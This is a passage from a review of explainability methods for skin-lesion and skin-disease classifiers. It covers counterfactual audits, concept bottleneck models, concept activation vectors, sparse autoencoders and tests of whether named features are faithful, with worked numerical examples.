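Several newer methods try to replace or supplement the single heat map. Hinns and Martens average the heat over named parts of many images and list the results in a table. In one test, they put watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs and trained a network to tell zebras from horses. The average heat was 0.0135 for watermarks, 0.0051 for manes and 0.0013 for hooves. A developer could see from this that the network was relying on watermarks, without looking through every map. Hinns and Martens tested their method on everyday photographs, but they describe an earlier method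 that did something similar for ink in skin images, one feature at a time. Such a table still depends on the underlying heat maps and on someone naming the right parts.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) attaches phrases to a classifier's evidence and shows where on the image each one applies. On HAM10000, most of the phrases applied to the edge of the lesion or the skin around it. For ordinary moles, the area marked "irregular shape" was a ring that left out the pigmented centre. Border shape is a real clinical sign, so this may be reasonable. For melanoma, the phrases included "scaly patches", which are not a usual sign of it. A phrase gives the dermatologist a reason to check, but it may be only the nearest match in the method's vocabulary.

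Hossain and colleagues change the classifier itself. Their model sorts image patches into groups that recur across the training data and computes the diagnosis from those groups. It then reports which groups mattered, how much, and where they are. The researchers ran a deletion test on the groups instead of the pixels. On HAM10000, the average output over the test was 0.767 when they removed the most important groups first and 0.872 when they removed groups at random. The ranking was therefore informative on average, although the results varied more between images than between the two orders. The model also diagnosed better than the ordinary network when built on a ResNet-50 (AUC 0.923 against 0.891), but worse when built on a MobileNet (0.892 against 0.912).

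The groups have no names. Labels such as "pigment-pattern-like" are the researchers' descriptions of example patches, so a person again has to do part of the interpretation. In their example of a mole from HAM10000, the most important group lay along the boundary and the adjacent skin, much like the phrases in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*.

Two of the methods that Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues tested replace the network with a simpler model that imitates it. One, CME, produced a decision tree based on 25 clinical concepts, in which a specialist can correct a concept and see how the diagnosis changes. The tree matched the original network with an AUC of 0.88. The other, ICE, had a relative error of 11.83%. The researchers interpret these figures as about one incorrect explanation in ten, although neither measures how many explanations are incorrect. They also point out that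 CME can describe the network only in terms of the concepts it was given. If rulers are not among those concepts, the tree may look medically sensible even when the network relies on rulers.

### Interpretable models, validation or debugging

Rudin argues for abandoning post hoc explanations because they imitate the model imperfectly. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. The interpretable models she recommends avoid this problem, provided that their features match their names.

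Ghassemi and colleagues also doubt that current explanations can justify a decision about one patient, but they propose validation as the remedy. The surgical-marking study shows that validation can either expose a fault or miss it. A test under altered conditions exposed the fault, but the network had already been approved, and its AUC on unmarked images was 0.969. Validation finds a spurious cue only if the cue doesn't predict the diagnosis in the test images.

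Developers who defend heat maps mostly claim only that the maps help them find such cues. Attia and Mukherjee found some support for this. In 52% of their 3,000 images, more than 40% of the heat lay in the border of the image, and the maps repeatedly marked a ruler in the upper right corner. The researchers used the maps to separate lesions from background, repainted the background in various skin tones and retrained the network. Errors caused by a changed background fell nearly fourfold. Accuracy on ordinary test images did not differ significantly, at 84.8% before retraining and 83.6% after.

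The maps did not have to be right about every image to be useful, but they needed a good deal of correction first. The researchers erased the ruler corner and excluded the outer 20% of the image, then treated what remained as the lesion, so some of the success came from knowing that lesions are usually in the middle. Repainting with random backgrounds also worked, which suggests that the variety of backgrounds mattered more than realistic skin tones.

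A developer who suspects that a ruler in the image is affecting the model's output can also remove the ruler and see whether the output changes. A dermatologist checking a PASI of 10.4 for one patient usually cannot run that test.

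## Experiments that alter skin images to see what changes the prediction

Developers who suspect that a ruler in an image affects the prediction can test this by erasing it. Counterfactual images can also reveal cues that nobody suspected. A second network makes these images by altering a photograph until the classifier changes its prediction, for example from harmless mole to melanoma. A dermatologist then compares the original and altered images and describes the differences. If the mole has become darker and the skin around it pinker, the classifier probably responds to at least one of these changes.

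### What makes a counterfactual useful

The alteration has to move the classifier's score across the decision threshold while keeping the image close to the original. A photograph of another patient's melanoma would also change the prediction, but it would differ from the original in so many ways that nobody could tell which difference mattered.

The altered image also has to look real, because faint noise that means nothing to a person is often enough to change a network's output. *Using Deep Image Priors to Generate Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that a conventional method applied to dermoscopic images produced such noise instead of readable changes to the lesion.

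Finally, the generator should change only features that affect the classifier's output. A CycleGAN trained to turn moles into melanomas would darken a mole even if darkness had no effect on that output, because it learns how the lesions differ, not how the classifier distinguishes them. Mertes and colleagues therefore added the classifier's decision to the training objective.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds that each counterfactual should ideally change a single concept, that a set of them should cover everything the model uses, and that such requirements can conflict.

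### How the generator learns

The best-known audit of this kind in dermatology is by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. They adapted a GAN method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. The generator G receives a photograph x and a target c, which is one of ten ranges for the classifier's output. If the target is 0.9 to 1.0, the classifier f should give the new image a score of about 0.95. In simplified form, the generator learns to minimise three penalties:

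Loss = realism penalty + KL(target, f(G(x, c))) + 3 × |x − G(G(x, c), c₀)|

The realism penalty comes from a discriminator, as in any GAN. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the classifier's output equals the target and grows as the two move apart. For a target of 0.95, an output of 0.35 gives a penalty of 0.82, and an output of 0.85 gives only 0.05. For the last penalty, the generator converts the altered image back to the original's score range, c₀, and the result should match the original photograph. This discourages needless changes such as removing hair, because the generator would have to put every hair back.

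The factor of 3 is a compromise between two of the requirements. The earlier version of the method used 100, which kept the images closer to the originals. DeGrave and colleagues lowered it step by step, judging the images by eye, until the differences were large enough to see.

They also changed the discriminator. The earlier discriminator compared images generated to get a high melanoma score with real images that had high scores. If those real images happened to show more brown spots on the surrounding skin, the generator would learn to add brown spots, even if the classifier ignored them. The new discriminator compares each generated image with real images of any score, so adding brown spots no longer makes a generated image look more like the real ones.

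As a further safeguard, each photograph gets both a benign and a malignant counterfactual, and the dermatologist compares the two with each other. If the generator slightly blurs every image it makes, both versions are blurred, so the blur doesn't count as a difference.

### The 2023 audit

DeGrave and colleagues examined five convolutional classifiers. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic model, and ModelDerm 2018 is an earlier version of software approved in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps. SIIM-ISIC is a smaller copy of the model that won a melanoma competition in 2020. Developers of other models declined to share them.

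Each generator works for only one classifier and one kind of image. The researchers studied five classifiers using dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive and clinical photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, so they had to train ten generators, each taking between a week and a month. They kept only images whose counterfactuals succeeded and looked clean for all five classifiers, which left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 clinical photographs. With one pair of counterfactuals per image for each classifier, this gave 960 pairs.

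Two dermatologists annotated the pairs independently, without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which image was the malignant version. They chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then listed the differences. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the researchers turned these descriptions into a menu for the rest. At the reported pace of 20 pairs in half an hour, the full set would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

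The most frequent difference for every classifier was the darkness of the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. Several other features also had a consistent effect, but some pushed different classifiers in opposite directions:

| Feature | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant |
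| Darker background skin | More malignant in clinical photographs |
| Brown spots on background skin | More malignant or more benign, depending on the classifier |
| Hair | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in clinical photographs |
| Prominent skin grooves | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm, rarely noted for the others |
| Pinker image | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma |

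Dermatologists also use the darkness of a lesion and its number of colours. Some of the background features may carry indirect information, since brown spots can reflect sun exposure and skin grooves can indicate the part of the body. But DeGrave and colleagues found no literature establishing these features as signs dermatologists commonly use. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, suggests that a classifier could learn to associate hair with melanoma if many of the melanomas in its training set happened to be on hairy skin.

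Counterfactuals can also help explain a single error. ModelDerm classified one melanoma as benign, and the counterfactual it classified as malignant had a lighter lesion, more redness and less hair. A dermatologist would not normally take a lighter lesion as a sign of melanoma, so comparing the two images reveals a fault that a heat map over the lesion would not show.

The frequencies in the audit don't measure how strongly a feature affects the output. Dermatologists might miss a small change in colour that has a large effect, whereas a darker lesion is easy to see. They agreed most with Scanoma about which image looked more malignant, although other classifiers diagnosed better, so their agreement with a classifier doesn't measure its accuracy either.

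### Lighting and background skin

DeGrave and colleagues confirmed one of their findings without a generator. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 ISIC images mathematically, much as a camera does when correcting white balance, and ran the classifiers again. Making the images pinker shifted DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, which ranges from 0 to 1. A drop that large could move an unchanged lesion's score from 0.60 to 0.43, below a threshold of 0.5.

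This is the strongest evidence in the audit, because the researchers controlled exactly what changed. They could not check most of the other features this way because no reliable tool could add, say, an atypical pigment network without changing anything else.

In the clinical photographs, darker background skin was the second most frequent difference. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. In some counterfactuals the darker area was a shadow or a rim that made the lesion look larger, but in others all the skin was darker. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the generator had changed the skin tone or the lighting, because a generator can entangle the two.

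Either explanation would be a concern for patients with dark skin. A classifier that responds to skin tone may raise more false alarms on dark skin, and one that responds only to lighting may do so indirectly, because camera makers have often tuned colour for light skin.

Measuring skin tone doesn't easily separate the two explanations. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) tested three ways of estimating skin tone on synthetic images with a known amount of pigment and 18 kinds of lighting. Pigment alone accounted for only 39% to 50% of the variation in the estimates, and pigment and lighting together accounted for 68% to 72%.

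Before the audit, the researchers also tested the five classifiers on 282 images from DDI, a collection of clinical photographs that has biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and includes many patients with dark skin. None of the classifiers performed satisfactorily. Skin tone may be only part of the reason, because DDI also contains uncommon diseases and lesions so hard to diagnose that they needed a biopsy.

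Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate these causes with newer models, including the foundation model DermLIP. They compared results on DDI, where skin tone varies but the diseases are matched, with results on a second collection where both vary. As their title indicates, they concluded that disease matters more than skin tone. If so, the dependence on darker skin that DeGrave and colleagues found may be real without explaining most of the poor performance on DDI.

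### What a counterfactual can miss

*DISSECT* (2021) criticizes Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration because its generator needs only one way to change the prediction. If either a darker lesion or less hair would be enough, the generator may always darken the lesion, and the dermatologists would never learn that the classifier also responds to hair. A feature missing from the results may therefore still affect the prediction.

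Rare objects are also likely to be missing, because the generator learns from ordinary images. DeGrave and colleagues give patches as an example. Jin and Ghassemi inserted patches into images and found that classifiers were sensitive to them.

Dermatologists can report only the differences they notice and can describe. The free-text stage helped because it didn't restrict them to a checklist, but a classifier may depend on a texture that has no name in medicine.

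Another problem is that the generator is itself a deep network that nobody can fully explain. DeGrave and colleagues retrained generators and found that the same features varied between the benign and malignant versions. This shows the results are repeatable, but generators of the same design could share a bias.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, alter images without using a generator. For an image that the classifier labels as benign, they find the most similar image that it labels as malignant and identify a minimal set of pixels in it that is sufficient for that prediction. They then gradually shift the pixels in a small rectangle of the benign image towards the values of those pixels, and enlarge the rectangle if the prediction doesn't change.

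One method for altering images was compared with a GAN and a diffusion model on 277 skin images. When a changed prediction counted only if the image had changed little, the method succeeded more often than either generator. The generators succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed, but some of their images showed what looked like a different lesion. The GAN's altered images also resembled each other far more than the original images did, which suggests that it had learned one standard way to make the classifier label a lesion malignant.

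Kelly and colleagues argue that realism can hinder an audit. Developers should know if a small change that looks nothing like disease can switch a prediction from "benign" to "malignant", so it makes sense to drop realism when testing how fragile a classifier is. But a dermatologist can't easily name what changed in a discoloured patch, and such a patch may never occur in a clinic. DeGrave and colleagues wanted to know how classifiers respond to realistic images, so they needed a generator. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find their images useful.

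### Testing the audit itself

An audit can be wrong in the same way as a heat map, so it also needs a test with a known answer. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) devised one in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They built a diffusion model with a separate control for each feature on a dermoscopy checklist, such as pigmentation, blood vessels or blue-whitish veil. Turning a control from 0 to 1 should add its feature to a generated lesion. They also trained classifiers that each detect one of these features instead of melanoma. If the audit works, a classifier trained to detect pigmentation should respond most to the pigmentation control.

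The first version of the test failed. Because of its training images, the classifier for blue-whitish veil responded more to blood vessels and pigmentation than to the veil. The group labelled as having more veil differed from the other group only slightly in veil (0.33 standard deviations) but much more in blood vessels (1.22). The researchers then paired images that differed in one feature and were similar in the others. After this, the audit identified the right feature for all 16 classifiers, which covered four features, and for all 12 classifiers trained with labels from a second model, which covered only three.

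The researchers also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses, from which they could learn nothing about melanoma. Eleven still responded most to pigmentation, probably because changing it alters the image a great deal. Classifiers trained on the real diagnoses responded about four times as strongly. Ranking pigmentation first is therefore weak evidence unless its effect is also larger than in classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses. DeGrave and colleagues made no such comparison for their frequencies. However, a generator's tendencies alone can't easily explain why pinker images had opposite effects on DeepDerm and Scanoma, and the colour shifts separately confirmed that result.

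The audit of real melanoma classifiers included vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. More pigmentation raised the melanoma score of all 15 classifiers trained on one dataset and all six trained on another. The average rise for the 15 was 3.12 in log-odds, which would raise a probability from 5% to 54%. Changing only the overall colour of an image also changed the score, by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, and darker images scored higher. Newer architectures thus share some of the dependence on colour that DeGrave and colleagues found in 2023.

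The controls did not isolate single features, though. The pigmentation control increased the blue-whitish veil by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation itself by only 3.2, according to a separate model that rated the images. A further analysis attributed little of the effect to the veil and about as much to general colour as to pigmentation. But the measured changes explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the classifiers' responses, and no dermatologist reviewed the images. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the classifiers respond to pigmentation and colour together than that they respond to either alone.

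### ABELE: examples for the person making the diagnosis

These audits describe a classifier's general behaviour, which is mainly useful to developers and regulators. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti and colleagues, 2020) introduced ABELE, which instead explains a single prediction. It generates images and shows the user some that the classifier puts in the same class as the original (exemplars) and others that it puts in a different class (counter-exemplars). *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2024) adapted ABELE to a ResNet trained on dermoscopic images of eight kinds of lesion.

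ABELE turns the image into 256 numbers using an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. It varies these numbers to create similar images, runs the classifier on them and fits a small decision tree to the resulting labels. It then picks examples that follow the tree's rules. For one basal cell carcinoma, the rule was that the diagnosis changes to a vascular lesion if number 219 rises above 0.07. Dermatologists don't see this rule, and it would be of little use to them because number 219 has no medical meaning. They see only the pictures and have to work out which difference between them affected the prediction.

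Metta and colleagues tested ABELE in an online survey with 156 participants, 27% of whom had a background in medicine or dermatology. In each of ten cases, participants saw an unlabelled lesion with examples of two diagnoses and chose between them. They were right 82% of the time on average, and those with a medical background were right 91% of the time. No group worked without examples, so the survey can't show how much the examples helped.

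Participants also rated their confidence in the classifier's diagnosis, which rose on average from 67.7% before they saw the explanation to 77.1% afterwards. In the sixth case, the classifier was wrong. Confidence in this diagnosis started lower than in any other, at 53.1%, but the explanation raised it the most, by 22%. Metta and colleagues suggest that consistent advice wore down the participants' initial resistance. The medical participants were more wary. Their confidence averaged 78% over the first five cases, 56% in the sixth and 64% in the last four.

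The quality of the examples also depends on the autoencoder. Its error in rebuilding images ranged from 0.08 for the most common kind of lesion to 0.24 for the rarest, so the examples are probably least reliable for diseases that clinicians seldom see. Metta and colleagues acknowledge that their images may not represent the full range of skin colours.

### What an audit of a severity model would involve

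A severity model predicts a score instead of choosing between diagnoses, so a researcher first has to decide how large a change in the score matters. In the example with a PASI of 10.4, the trunk scored 3 for redness. A generator could make one version of the photograph that scores 2 and another that scores 4, and dermatologists could list the differences without knowing which was which. They would look for changes in scale, plaque size and lighting as well as redness.

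Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, developed generators of altered images for models that output a number and tested them on portraits and synthetic images. They found that changing the number significantly required large changes to the image, so altering only a few features was harder than with classifiers. The features that changed also depended on the number's starting value. Auditing a model on images of mild psoriasis might therefore reveal little about how it scores severe psoriasis.

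Colour would need special care because, although a melanoma classifier should ignore the tint of the light, a redness score has to respond to the colour of the plaques. Researchers could recolour only the plaques in one set of photographs and the whole image in another. A good model's redness score would change in the first set and barely change in the second.

If the model failed this test, the error could easily affect treatment. Suppose a warm lamp raises the redness score by half a point in every region. In the earlier example, a whole point in every region adds 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.9 to the PASI, so the lamp would add 0.95. A patient who scored 10.4 under this lamp would score 9.45 in neutral light, which is below the threshold for the drug.

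No one appears to have published a counterfactual audit of a model that scores the severity of skin disease. Zhu and colleagues used their psoriasis scoring model to test their image generator. An audit would have to use the generator to test the scoring model, and the generator would have to be trained on separate labels so that the two don't share errors.

Researchers could test the effect of lighting without an image generator by photographing the same patient under two lamps, much as Winkler and colleagues photographed the same moles with and without ink. They wouldn't need to know the correct score, because the disease is the same in both photographs. If a model scores them differently, at least one score must be wrong.

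## Tests of models that work through named clinical features

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer only from named features, such as streaks or scaling, whereas audits with altered images are used to infer which features a finished model responds to. A clinician can compare each of the bottleneck model's features with the photograph and correct the ones that are wrong. Ru and colleagues consider dermatology well suited to this design, because dermatologists already describe a lesion's form before they name the disease. But the design helps only if each value measures the feature it is named for.

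### Two steps and a correction

The first step of a concept bottleneck model is an ordinary deep network that turns the image into a short list of feature values, often between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The second step is usually a weighted sum:

Score = constant + w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose a model for dermoscopic images uses three features. A dermatologist sees that the "blue-whitish veil" in one image is only a reflection in the gel, so they set that feature's value to 0.

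| Feature | Predicted value | Weight | Contribution | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular streaks | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Regular pigment network | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Constant | | | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| **Score** | | | **0.85** | **−0.35** |
| **Probability of melanoma** | | | **70%** | **41%** |

With a threshold of 50%, the correction changes the answer from melanoma to harmless mole. With a heat map, the dermatologist could see that the map marked the reflection, but could not tell the network to ignore it.

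*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a public collection of dermoscopic images. The model wrongly diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, mainly because it had given a high value to "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When the researchers set this value to zero, the diagnosis became correct. The example shows that changing a feature's value can correct a diagnosis, but not how often a clinician who didn't know the right answer would find the faulty feature.

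The design also made the model less accurate. When about five features accounted for nearly all of each decision, it diagnosed 72.8% of the images correctly, compared with 79.4% for the ordinary network it was built from. Two earlier kinds of bottleneck model reached 61.4% and 64.6% under the same limit.

### Concept activation vectors

Researchers can also test a finished network for a named feature without rebuilding it. They collect images that show the feature, say an irregular border, and images that don't. They run both groups through the network, record the numbers that one layer computes for each image, and fit a simple classifier that separates the two groups. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the images with the feature. The network's sensitivity to the feature is then

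Sensitivity = gradient of the score · concept activation vector

Suppose the layer outputs only two numbers, and the vector for an irregular border is (0.6, 0.8). If the melanoma score rises by 0.5 for each unit of the first number and falls by 0.2 for each unit of the second, the sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.14. A small step towards "irregular border" therefore raises the melanoma score. A method called TCAV repeats this calculation for many images and reports the share with a positive sensitivity.

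The vector captures whatever distinguishes the two groups of example images. If most of the lesions with irregular borders are melanomas and most of the others are moles, the vector may represent melanoma in general. The test would then indicate that irregular borders affect the network's score, even if the network doesn't use them.

*MelanomaNet* (Ilyosbekov, 2025) applied a fast version of the method to a convolutional network that sorts dermoscopic images into eight diagnoses. The network diagnosed 85.6% of the test images correctly and found 74.5% of the melanomas. Each diagnosis comes with signed scores for four warning signs of melanoma: asymmetry, irregular border, several colours and large diameter. For one melanoma that the network diagnosed correctly, large diameter supported the diagnosis (+5.32), but the other three signs opposed it (−2.77 for asymmetry). For one harmless mole,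 large diameter and several colours supported the diagnosis of a mole.

A dermatologist would find these scores hard to use because they can't show whether the network treats asymmetry as evidence against melanoma or the vector labelled "asymmetry" represents something else. The diameter is also doubtful because MelanomaNet measures it in pixels, so a small mole photographed from close up counts as large. Ilyosbekov acknowledges that the explanations can't guarantee that the network follows clinical logic, and proposes future studies with dermatologists.

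### How MONET labels features without hand annotation

Researchers can use MONET, a vision-language model from 2024, to find a new feature without the labelled images that ordinary bottleneck models need or the example images that concept activation vectors need. According to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models from unimodal dermatology*, MONET's developers trained it on 105,550 pairs of skin images and text from PubMed and textbooks. As with DermLIP, training makes an image and its description produce similar lists of numbers. A researcher can then enter a word such as "ulcer" and compare its list with the list for each image in a collection. The images with the most similar lists should show ulcers.

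These similarities can serve as the feature values in a bottleneck model. Developers can also use them to audit a dataset, for example by checking whether malignant images contain more pen marks than benign ones. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a review, reports that dermatologists verified MONET's labels and that MONET outperformed models trained on hand-labelled collections.

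A similarity score measures the feature only indirectly. Signs and diseases appear together in textbook captions, so an image could score high for "scale" partly because it looks like psoriasis. The feature value would then already contain some of the diagnosis that the second step is supposed to produce.

### Sparse autoencoders

MONET can score only the features that someone thinks to ask about. A sparse autoencoder instead searches the model's internal numbers for features, each of which corresponds to a combination of channels. This can separate the meanings of a polysemantic channel, such as the one that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers.

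An encoder turns the model's numbers, x, into a much longer list of features, h, and replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from h. Training minimises

Loss = |x − rebuilt x|² + λ × (sum of the values in h)

The first term keeps the information, and the second keeps most of the features at zero.

Suppose a network has only two channels but stores three features in them: streaks as (1, 0), a veil as (0, 1) and a ruler as (0.7, 0.7). An image with a ruler produces (0.7, 0.7). The autoencoder could rebuild this exactly from streaks and a veil with a value of 0.7 each, or from the ruler alone with a value of 1. The penalty is lower for the ruler because its value of 1 is less than the total of 1.4 for streaks and a veil. Someone who looked only at the two channels might conclude that the image showed streaks and a veil.

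Sparse autoencoders assume that few features are present at once and that the model combines them by simple addition. Accurate reconstruction also doesn't prove that the features are meaningful. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026), a study of CT and MRI scans, included a network with random weights as a control. The autoencoders reconstructed up to 91.5% of the variation in the random network's values, compared with 94.1% for a trained medical model. But classifiers that used the random network's features reached an AUC of at most 0.65 in recognising anatomy. The trained models had an AUC of about 0.91, and their best features retained over 90% of it.

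### DermFM-Zero

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DermFM-Zero*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a dermatology foundation model. The autoencoder learned its features from a large collection of skin images without feature labels, and it had eight times as many features as the model used numbers to describe an image. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to diagnose from these features, with a penalty that set the weights of uninformative ones to zero. They named each remaining feature by using the model's text encoder to match it with a term from a medical vocabulary.

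To check whether the features corresponded to real signs, the researchers used 827 dermoscopic images of melanomas and moles that experts had already labeled. For each sign, they counted how many of the 50 images with the strongest response showed it. The last column gives the number expected in 50 randomly chosen images.

| Sign | DermFM-Zero | MONET | CLIP | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
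| Streaks | 32 | 29 | 11 | 20 |
| Dots and globules | 47 | 45 | 42 | 42 |
| Pigment network | 47 | 40 | 26 | 33 |
| Pigmentation | 39 | 35 | 22 | 21 |

CLIP is a general-purpose model trained on images and text from the internet. DermFM-Zero did best for every sign, but its 47 images with dots and globules are weaker evidence than they seem, because 84% of all the images had them. Its result for streaks is further above chance, but 18 of the 50 images with the strongest response had no streaks, so a dermatologist could not treat a high value as proof of streaks.

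Yan and colleagues also compared three ways of diagnosing from each model. An unrestricted linear classifier used all of the model's numbers, a bottleneck model used preset concepts from an expert vocabulary, and another used the sparse autoencoder's features. They tested melanoma diagnosis on the dermoscopic images and the distinction between malignant and benign lesions on 3,056 clinical photographs. The figures are AUCs:

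| Task | Model | Unrestricted | Preset concepts | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | DermFM-Zero | 0.947 | 0.911 | 0.939 |
| Melanoma | MONET | 0.760 | 0.811 | 0.765 |
| Melanoma | CLIP | 0.819 | 0.757 | 0.707 |
| Malignancy | DermFM-Zero | 0.956 | 0.869 | 0.933 |
| Malignancy | MONET | 0.627 | 0.786 | 0.559 |
| Malignancy | CLIP | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.765 |

The paper is inconsistent about MONET's score of 0.765. One sentence gives it as the result with preset concepts, but a later sentence and the chart attribute it to the sparse autoencoder and give 0.811 for preset concepts. The second reading fits the rest of the results, so the fair comparison for DermFM-Zero's 0.939 is 0.811, or better, the 0.911 that DermFM-Zero itself scored with preset concepts.

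When applied to MONET and CLIP, the autoencoder's features did worse than preset concepts in both tasks. Yan and colleagues conclude that the method works only if the underlying model has already learned well-organised, clinically relevant features, and they credit DermFM-Zero's training on skin images. But MONET was also trained on skin images, so such training is not enough by itself. Wesp and colleagues found cleaner features in a general-purpose model than in a biomedical one, though they studied scans rather than skin images and used a very different measure of clean features.

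In the most practical experiment, on spurious cues, the researchers assembled training images in which every melanoma had a ruler in view and no benign lesion did. They reversed this in the test images, so a classifier that relied on rulers would fail. They made similar sets for purple pen marks and hair. For each cue, they identified the five features that responded most strongly to it and set them to zero. This raised the classifiers' AUCs by 12% to 38% without retraining.

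This is stronger evidence than the feature names because the researchers changed the features and observed the effect on the output. It also doesn't depend on the names, since the researchers chose the features by their response to images with the cue. However, the researchers knew which cue to look for and had made it far more misleading than it would be in ordinary data. They don't report whether removing the features reduced accuracy on images without rulers, pen marks or hair.

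Clinicians have not yet tested the features. In one of the paper's experiments, 34 clinicians diagnosed lesions before and after seeing DermFM-Zero's suggestions, and their accuracy rose from 50% to 61%. But they saw only the three most probable diagnoses, not the features behind them.

### Hidden information in the feature values

A feature's value can carry information about something other than that feature, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose neither of two moles has a blue-whitish veil. The first step of a bottleneck model gives the veil a value of 0.05 for one mole and 0.25 for the other, which lies beside a ruler. A dermatologist would take both values to mean "no veil" and correct neither. With the weight of 1.5 from the earlier example, the difference still adds 0.3 to the second mole's melanoma score. Small differences like this can add up across dozens of features.

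Leakage can be so severe that the feature names don't matter. De Santis and colleagues replaced the feature names in a bottleneck model for bird photographs with random words, and the model still performed as well as the ordinary network while using only one or two features per decision. The training labels marked a feature as present only in images of the species it was assigned to, so the feature stood for the species. When the researchers labelled the features without regard to species, random words did much worse.

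Developers can reduce leakage by limiting how many features contribute to a decision. In the same experiment, real features did better than random words when about five contributed, but the advantage disappeared at ten or more. The limit helps to explain the lower accuracy on skin images, because it leaves the model less hidden information to use. Even under a strict limit, random words did better than chance, so some leakage remains.

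Leakage also affects how to interpret DermFM-Zero's AUC of 0.939. A sparse autoencoder learns to preserve nearly everything in the original numbers, so a classifier that uses its features should come close to the unrestricted one. The researchers named the features afterwards, so replacing every name with a random word would leave the AUC at 0.939. The features are faithful in that the classifier uses them, but its accuracy is no evidence that "erosion" or "irregular" describes them correctly.

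### Wrong names

DermFM-Zero's naming method can produce wrong names even when the features are clear. It gives each feature a different term and chooses the combination with the highest total similarity. Suppose two features both respond to black pigment. Feature A has a similarity of 0.9 to "black" and 0.2 to "erosion", and feature B has 0.8 and 0.3. Naming A "black" and B "erosion" gives a total of 1.2, while the reverse gives 1.0. The method therefore names feature B "erosion", although "black" fits it much better. A dermatologist who found no erosion in the image would set the feature to zero and remove evidence of black pigment.

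"Erosion" was among the terms that counted towards melanoma in DermFM-Zero's classifier. Yan and colleagues regard this as clinically coherent, but the term might also have been assigned because a better one had already been used.

Wesp and colleagues tested automatic names more directly. A vision-language model described each feature after examining images that activated it strongly. In a separate run, the same model received the images with five descriptions and had to pick the right one. It picked correctly for 70 of 100 features from the biomedical model and 83 of 100 from the general-purpose one, compared with 20 expected by chance. The names are therefore informative, but the test used only the cleanest features of each model, and no radiologist checked the descriptions.

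De Santis and colleagues call a feature's name "only a hypothesis". They have GPT-4.1 suggest a name and label about 1,000 images for the presence of the named feature. They then train a new first step for the model on those labels and use it in place of the autoencoder's features. This ties each feature's value more closely to its name. For skin images, the new features matched GPT-4.1's labels on unseen images with an average AUC of 0.81, but only 0.67 for the worst tenth. GPT-4.1's labels may also be wrong. Some features for ordinary moles had names about skin tone, which the researchers attribute to the highlighting they added to the images before naming.

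### Few labels and a short vocabulary

Labels from dermatologists would be more reliable than automatic ones, but they are scarce. SkinCon, a widely used collection of clinical photographs in which experts labelled 48 features, has fewer than 4,000 images. In *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) combined SkinCon with three other sources to obtain 20,411 records. Two of these sources had only written descriptions, from which a language model extracted the features. Such descriptions usually mention only the features that are present, so a feature that isn't mentioned may have been absent or just not recorded.

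Labels from one collection can't always train a model for another kind of image. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out that the labelled features of dermoscopic images include pigment network and streaks, while those of clinical photographs include plaques, nodules and crusts. Their system places these vocabularies in one shared space, using generated definitions, synonyms and counter-examples for each feature. This can connect features that hospitals name differently. But the system can't get a value for pigment network from a clinical photograph that doesn't show one.

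Machine labels are a cheap alternative. De Santis and colleagues paid about 14 cents per feature to have GPT-4.1 label the images, or roughly $10 for all 73 skin features. However, only experts can determine whether the labels are accurate.

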